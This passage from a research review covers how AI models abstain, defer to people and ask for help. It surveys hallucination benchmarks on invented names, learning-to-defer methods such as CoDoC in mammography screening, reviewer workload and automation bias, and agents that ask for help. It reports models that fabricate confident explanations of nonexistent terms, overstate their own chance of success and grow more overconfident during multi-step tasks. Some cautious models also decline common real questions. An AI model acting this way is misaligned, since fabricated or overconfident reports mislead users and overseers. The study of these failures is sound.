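When researchers ask about something they invented, they know that the model can't have the answer. For *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names for bacteria. Some were plain English, such as "Blue Apple", and others combined a real genus with a false species, such as *Escherichia phantasmus*. The researchers asked 57 models whether their knowledge of each was limited, intermediate or extensive, and two of the three prompts also let the model answer that it had no information. The leading models answered "intermediate" or "extensive" in at most 0.5% of cases, and the weakest did so in about 65%.

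In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) report much worse results. They made 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that occurred in a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. They then asked 21 models, most of them small and open, several kinds of question, and counted every response that wasn't an abstention as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates for invented medical, scientific and legal terms.

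| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

The form of the question explains much of the contrast between the two studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on only 2.8% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but on 35.0% when asked what they meant, which presupposes that they exist. Münch and colleagues asked models only to rate their own knowledge, which invites doubt. A model that recognises a name as unfamiliar when asked about its familiarity can therefore still explain it when asked for an explanation, which is what users mostly ask for.

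The wording explains only part of the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed on 29.3% of invented events, places and creative works when asked directly whether they existed. Human raters found these invented names less specific than real ones, which may make them harder to recognise as false. Some of the invented terms also have a fairly obvious meaning. Levamisole is a real drug, so a model can sensibly explain "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by it, but Jung and Gonen would count a plain explanation as a hallucination.

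In their test, the models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. An abstention can still mislead. The researchers inspected 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false statements about related things.

Specialised training doesn't reliably help models recognise invented terms. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on about 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral, another medical model, did worse than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), and so did the legal model SaulLM on legal terms (90% against 64%).

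Invented names matter in practice mainly as a stand-in for rare real ones. Across models and question types, Jung and Gonen found a correlation of 0.76 between abstention on invented and on rare names, compared with 0.32 for invented and common names. Models that are cautious about invented names therefore tend to be cautious about rare ones, but the rates need not be equal. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in *HalluHard* (2026), a test with conversations of several turns, models tended to abstain on fabricated things but hallucinated far more often on little-cited papers and works in local galleries. The researchers attribute this to fragments of such information in the training data, which are enough to prompt an answer but not a correct one. This explanation agrees with the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switches off the default refusal.

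Web search often solves the easier case of an invented name, because the search finds nothing. For a rare real name, the search may find a few pages, and the model can still fill in the rest from weak memory.

### Older and newer models on the same questions

The clearest improvement is on specialist facts when the instructions favour abstention. In November 2025, only three models had an Omniscience Index above zero, and the best score was 4.8. The best score is now 54. The question set has changed since then, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the size of the gain. But the change can't explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on the new set. Models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, which is evidence that they hadn't memorised the answers.

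Newer models do not consistently fabricate less about invented names, at least among small open models. On the same invented terms, the fabrication rate, averaged over the four kinds of question, rose from 13% for Gemma 2 9B to 69% for its successor, Gemma 3 12B. Between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, it fell from 7% to 5% on terms but rose from 9% to 13% on events, places and creative works. Larger models were not reliably better either. In Qwen3, fabrication fell with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion model fabricated more than the 14-billion one on every kind of question.

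It is less clear whether training for reasoning still makes models worse at abstaining. Jung and Gonen found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, but they compared models from different families, so other differences could be responsible. GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less with medium reasoning than with low, but its medium reasoning often exceeded the length limit, and the researchers could count only the responses that reached a final answer. *HalluHard* finds that effective reasoning can reduce hallucinations but that more effort doesn't necessarily reduce them further. *AbstentionBench*, which reported the 24% fall, remains the cleaner comparison because each reasoning model had the same starting model as its counterpart, though both pairs date from 2025 or earlier.

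## Handing a case to a person, and stopping to ask during a task

When a system abstains, someone else usually has to handle the case, and that person can also be wrong. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it gives every abstention the same penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty with the person's expected loss on that case. The paper calls this learning to defer, and proves that it is equivalent to the older approach if the person's loss is constant.

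Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is very inaccurate when the tumour has no pigment. If it abstained whenever it was unsure, it would send these patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising such tumours, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when every error has the same cost and consulting the person is free. The system should defer input x if

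max_y P(y|x) ≤ P(M = Y|x)

where M is the person's answer and Y is the correct one. The left side is the chance that the system's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the person's answer is right.

Suppose a system has two cases and the person has time for one of them.

| Case | Chance that the system is right | Chance that the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
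| B | 90% | 98% |

The system is less sure about A. If it hands A to the person and answers B itself, the expected number of right answers is 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40. If it hands over B and answers A, the expected number is 0.60 + 0.98 = 1.58. Answering both itself gives 1.50, so handing over the less certain case is worse than consulting nobody.

If consulting the person carries a penalty of c, the system should defer only when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by at least c.

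A developer could train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the classifier's limited capacity on cases that the person handles well. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the person classifies the larger one perfectly. A linear classifier trained on everything fits neither group, whereas one trained with the person in mind can concentrate on the smaller group. Their method adds deferral to the classifier's list of classes and minimises the loss

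L = −log p_y − 1[m = y] log p_defer

where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class, p_defer is the probability of deferring, and 1[m = y] is 1 if the person's answer m was right and 0 otherwise. On examples that the person got wrong, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. On the others, the classifier can also lower its loss by deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the expected loss over all possible functions leads to the rule above. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to several experts, each of which can be a person or another model, with its own cost.

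A classifier that specialises in this way depends more on the person. If the person becomes unavailable, the classifier has to classify cases that counted for little in its training.

### A shift can change the person's accuracy too

The rule compares two estimates, and a distribution shift can make both inaccurate. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the person's recorded decisions come from the same distribution as later cases. A radiologist who has learned to read images from one make of scanner may be less accurate on images from another, but the system's estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is still based on the old images.

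The estimate can fail even if each radiologist works as before. People often have information that the system lacks, such as a woman's earlier mammograms. Suppose radiologists are right 95% of the time when they have earlier images and 75% of the time when they don't. At the old hospital, 90% of women have earlier images, so the radiologists' average accuracy is 93%. At a new hospital, only 20% do, so the average is 79%. If the system is right 85% of the time at both hospitals, it should defer to the radiologists at the old one and answer at the new one. But the current mammograms may look the same at both, in which case the system's input contains no sign of the difference.

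The staff who review cases also change. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. This helps when one reviewer replaces another, but not when a shift affects all of them.

To measure people's accuracy again, the operator needs cases with both a person's answer and the correct one. In ordinary use, people see only the cases that the system passes on, so the operator also has to send them a random sample of the cases that the system would have answered to learn how well people would do on those.

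### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; later published in *Nature Medicine*) describes CoDoC, a medical system of this kind that Google researchers developed with outside partners. CoDoC uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score and leaves the AI itself unchanged, because regulators or manufacturers often don't allow hospitals to modify it. For a set of past cases, the developers collect that score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. They then estimate whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each score, and they can adjust how much missed disease counts relative to false alarms. CoDoC defers to the clinicians when a case's score falls in the range where they did better.

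With few past cases, many ranges fit the data equally well, so CoDoC smooths the distributions of scores before comparing the AI with the clinicians. On large datasets, this gave nearly the same results as searching directly for the best thresholds, but it did better on a small American dataset.

Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, the percentage of people with the disease whom the system flags, followed by specificity, the percentage of people without the disease whom the system clears.

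| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, setting that favours sensitivity | 71.0 / 95.1 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| UK mammograms, setting that favours specificity | 68.3 / 96.9 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| US mammograms, with another developer's AI | 96.7 / 90.9 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, AI from manufacturer 3 | 89.2 / 67.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 |

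The British test covered 25,856 women. The clinicians' results come from the usual double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. With the setting that favours specificity, CoDoC reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about a fifth. The American sensitivity figures are less certain because they are based on only about 30 cancers.

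Deferring to a person can't help unless the person does better than the model on the deferred cases. For chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems but not on the two strongest. To test whether a better deferral rule would have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate ranges of confidence scores and trained it on the test data. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely outperformed those two systems alone. The confidence score didn't reveal where the radiologists were stronger, though other information about the images might have.

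### CoDoC at a new site

The most relevant test for distribution shift used images from an American community screening centre that had supplied no training data for the diagnostic AI. On its own, the AI was less accurate there. Dvijotham and colleagues left it unchanged but fitted a new CoDoC deferral rule to 8,783 cases from the centre, 139 of them with cancer. At the same cancer detection rate as a single radiologist, the new rule reduced recalls for further tests from 127 to 96 per 1,000 women, with people reading roughly half of the cases. The researchers also report an improvement after tuning on only 40 local cases.

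This is good evidence that an operator can adapt the deferral rule without retraining the diagnostic AI, but it tells us little about what happens before anyone has adapted the rule, which is when a new shift causes harm. Adapting the rule also takes time. In the British data, cancer diagnoses were established from biopsies over 39 months of follow-up.

CoDoC worked better with new readers, improving the sensitivity or specificity of every British reader whose decisions were not in its training data. It also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI gave too many false alarms, although its inputs did not include their ages. For these women it recovered much of the AI's lost accuracy but did no better than the human reader.

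All of these tests were simulations on past cases. The clinicians had read the images during their normal work, without seeing the AI's output. In a working system, they would know that the AI had handed them a case, and would see a higher share of difficult ones.

### Trials of other systems

Prospective trials have tested simpler ways of dividing the work. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which an AI system excluded low-risk mammograms from human reading. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the recall rate also rose by 14.8%, which did not meet the trial's criterion for being no worse than before. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary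 digital mammography but remained stable with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles.

In a Swedish randomised trial, an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The trial gives stronger evidence than simulations that sharing the work with AI can be safe in screening. However, the system divided cases by cancer risk and did not estimate how accurate the radiologist would be, so the trial doesn't directly test learning to defer.

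A system closer to CoDoC assigns CT scans of the liver to a model or a radiologist. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at early fibrosis. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports an Obuchowski index, a version of AUROC for diseases with several stages, of 0.92 on internal test data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets. The system reduced the number of scans radiologists assessed by between 73.7% and 92.0%. The system also adapted its model to the new data, so the modest loss at other sites doesn't show how well it would perform without adaptation.

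### When reviewers receive twice as many cases

A system whose confidence falls correctly after a shift will defer more cases, and people must be available to review them. Suppose a service receives 1,000 cases a day and defers 20% of them, or 200. Four reviewers who each spend eight minutes per case can handle 240 in an eight-hour day, which is enough.

A shift then doubles the deferral rate to 40%. The reviewers receive 400 cases a day and fall behind by 160. After five days, 800 cases are waiting, more than three days' work. The service has three obvious ways to avoid this:

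- It can employ seven reviewers instead of four, if it can find them in time.
- The four reviewers can cut the time per case to 4.8 minutes. If this lowers their accuracy from 95% to 80%, they make 80 errors a day on the 400 cases instead of 20.
- The system can keep the 160 extra cases. If it is right on 60% of them and an unhurried reviewer would be right on 95%, this adds 56 errors a day.

Delays can grow sharply even when the reviewers have enough time in total. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and randomly varying arrivals and handling times, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

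s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. With eight minutes per case, this is about 15 minutes when the reviewer is busy 45% of the time. Doubling the number of cases raises it to 80 minutes.

The burden of consulting a person therefore depends on how many other cases the system is passing on. If a deferral rule's penalty for deferring was fixed when reviewers had time to spare, the rule will send them too many cases after a shift. CoDoC lets an operator add a further penalty, but raising it then makes the system answer more cases itself when its answers have become less reliable.

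### How people respond to a machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer may stop being an independent check on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

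In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the same model. This time, people answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it.

The additional answers were mostly wrong. In another experiment, people without AI declined 17% of the questions and got 28% of all questions right, so 66% of the answers they gave were wrong. People with access to AI declined only 1% and got 10% right, so about 90% of their answers were wrong. Yet their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. Since people with AI got fewer questions right in total, the AI must have led them to give wrong answers to some questions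 they would otherwise have got right, as well as to some they would have declined.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When every question came with a reminder of the payments, people without AI declined to answer 41% of the time and those with AI 8%. Over six questions, these results imply an average loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. The payments made people more careful, since they consulted the AI 4.5 times on average instead of 5.3, but did not come close to restoring the original willingness to decline.

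Even when the advice appeared automatically rather than on request, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% without payments and from 39% to 7% with them.

These experiments test an extreme case, with one kind of question, small payments and an AI that was almost always wrong. Nobody yet knows whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right, or with professionals who are responsible for the outcome. The experiments also didn't vary how confident the advice sounded. Still, they suggest that if a system includes its own tentative answer when it hands over a case, the reviewer may accept that answer instead of saying they don't know. A service can reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's answer.

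Telling people how confident a model is might help them decide when to rely on it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence made people's estimates better calibrated and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

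This remedy passes the model's confidence on to the user, including any mistakes in it. If a shift leaves the model overconfident, wording that faithfully reflects its confidence will make the user overconfident too.

### Why stopping during a task is different

A model that declines a question usually leaves the user where they started. An agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, may already have changed something by the time it becomes unsure. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. If it deletes the old copy and then finds that the new database can't store some of the records, stopping at that point leaves the company worse off than if the agent had never started.

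Abstaining can be harmful. A car that stops in a fast lane because its cameras can't identify an object puts its passengers in danger. How harmful abstaining is therefore depends on the agent's situation.

Small chances of error also accumulate. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and any error makes the task fail, the agent succeeds only 67% of the time. A perfectly calibrated agent that asks for help only when its confidence in the next step is below 95% would never ask. Some errors can also cause a distribution shift by leading the agent into situations unlike those in its training data, where its next decisions are less reliable.

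Whether to ask depends on the consequences of the next step as well as on confidence. If the step has probability p of being right, an error costs L, and asking costs k, the agent should follow Chow's rule and ask when

(1 − p) L > k

assuming that the person would prevent the error. Suppose p is 99% and asking takes five minutes of somebody's time. If an error would take 20 minutes to repair, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.2 minutes, and the agent should continue. If an error would destroy 1,000 minutes of work, the expected loss is 10 minutes, and the agent should ask. To apply this rule, the agent has to recognise which steps are hard to reverse, and a shift can affect that judgment too.

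### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers that include the right one at a guaranteed rate, to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability, and the method keeps the likelier ones. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave may see a metal bowl and a plastic one. If the actions for both bowls remain, it asks which one the person means.

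Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks because guaranteeing each step separately would not be enough. With a hit rate of 90% per step and independent misses, all the sets in a ten-step task would contain the right action only 35% of the time. They score each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. A threshold low enough to include the right action at that step also includes it at every other step, so the 90% hit rate applies to the whole task.

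The hit rate translates into a success rate only if the person chooses correctly when asked and the robot can carry out the chosen action. As with other conformal methods, the calibration tasks and later tasks must also come from the same distribution. If the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar objects, the language model may give a high probability to one wrong action, and the robot will carry it out without asking.

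### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must learn while it acts and can't recover from some mistakes. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. It tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent with a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. A small constant risk is therefore too high, and the usual method of learning by trying every action is too dangerous.

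The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues prove that for some problems, any agent either keeps asking at a constant rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For some other problems, they describe an algorithm that does nearly as well as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

The positive result depends on two main assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a rule simple enough for an agent to learn in an ordinary setting, where it can recover from its mistakes. The mentor's action in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations, with safety falling at most in proportion to the distance between them. The algorithm can then take an action on its own if the mentor has taken it in a nearby situation, and ask the mentor otherwise.

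This is a form of nearest-neighbour detection, and it needs a measure of distance that reflects safety. Thin ice may look much like a wet road to a camera, but it is far more dangerous to drive on. An agent that measures distance by appearance would treat the mentor's decision about the road as evidence about the ice. The theorem also assumes that the mentor is available whenever the agent asks. It shows that an agent can ask instead of knowing every danger in advance, if it can already tell which situations are alike in the ways that affect safety.

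### Whether models predict their own success

The decision to ask often depends on a model's prediction of whether it will succeed. Yang and colleagues tested this prediction on single problems by letting small open models either solve each problem or delegate it. Before training, two Qwen3 models attempted all 722 programming problems. Yang and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on either mathematics or science, with a reward of +1 when the choice matched the model's measured ability and −1 when it didn't.

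The table gives the results on the programming problems, which neither kind of training included. Macro F1 measures the quality of the choices by averaging two F1 scores, one for solving and one for delegating. Each score combines how often that choice was right with how often it was made when it was called for.

| Model | Trained to choose on | Solved in one attempt | Chose to solve | Macro F1 |
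|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Nothing | 56% | 100% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 58% | 83% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 57% | 87% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing | 68% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68% | 92% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 68% | 89% | 0.63 |

The choices improved on an unfamiliar kind of problem, and the models' ability to solve the problems did not decline. But the trained models still chose to solve many more problems than they could solve in one attempt. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker for the larger model, with a macro F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

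The models appeared to learn something about themselves as well as about the problems. Yang and colleagues compared each Qwen model's choices with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model. The choices had a correlation of between 0.22 and 0.32 with the model's own success rate when the other model's was held constant. The correlation with the other model's success rate was at most 0.09 when the model's own was held constant. This is stronger evidence of model-specific knowledge than Kadavath and colleagues found, although most of the variation in the choices remains unexplained.

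When the 4-billion-parameter model used self-assessment to choose which mathematics problems to pass to a much larger one, accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. Passing the same number at random gave 72%. Sending every problem to the larger model gave the highest accuracy, 86%, so self-assessment is useful here because it reduces use of the more expensive model.

This study's definition of ability would be too generous for many agents. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues counted a problem as solvable if any of five attempts succeeded. A model that solves a problem one time in five meets this standard 67% of the time, but an agent should not attempt an irreversible step with a 20% chance of success.

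In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that all the models they tested overestimated their chance of success, although most were better than random at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. On tasks with several steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models were no better than the others. If such a model stopped to ask only when its confidence fell below a threshold, it would become less likely to stop later in the task, when earlier errors have had time to accumulate.

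In a separate test, Barkan and colleagues let models decide whether to accept tasks when failure was costly. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After seeing their earlier failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, while others hardly changed. This feedback comes only after a model has failed, which may be too late if even one failure is unacceptable.

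Developers can also observe how often agents stop during real work. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) reported that on the most complex tasks, its programming agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Experienced users were more likely than new ones to let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. So experienced users rely more on noticing problems as they arise, and on the agent to raise the ones they miss. Counting the agent's questions doesn't show which ones were necessary, or when it should have asked but carried on. Finding those missed questions requires tasks where someone has established beforehand when the agent should stop.
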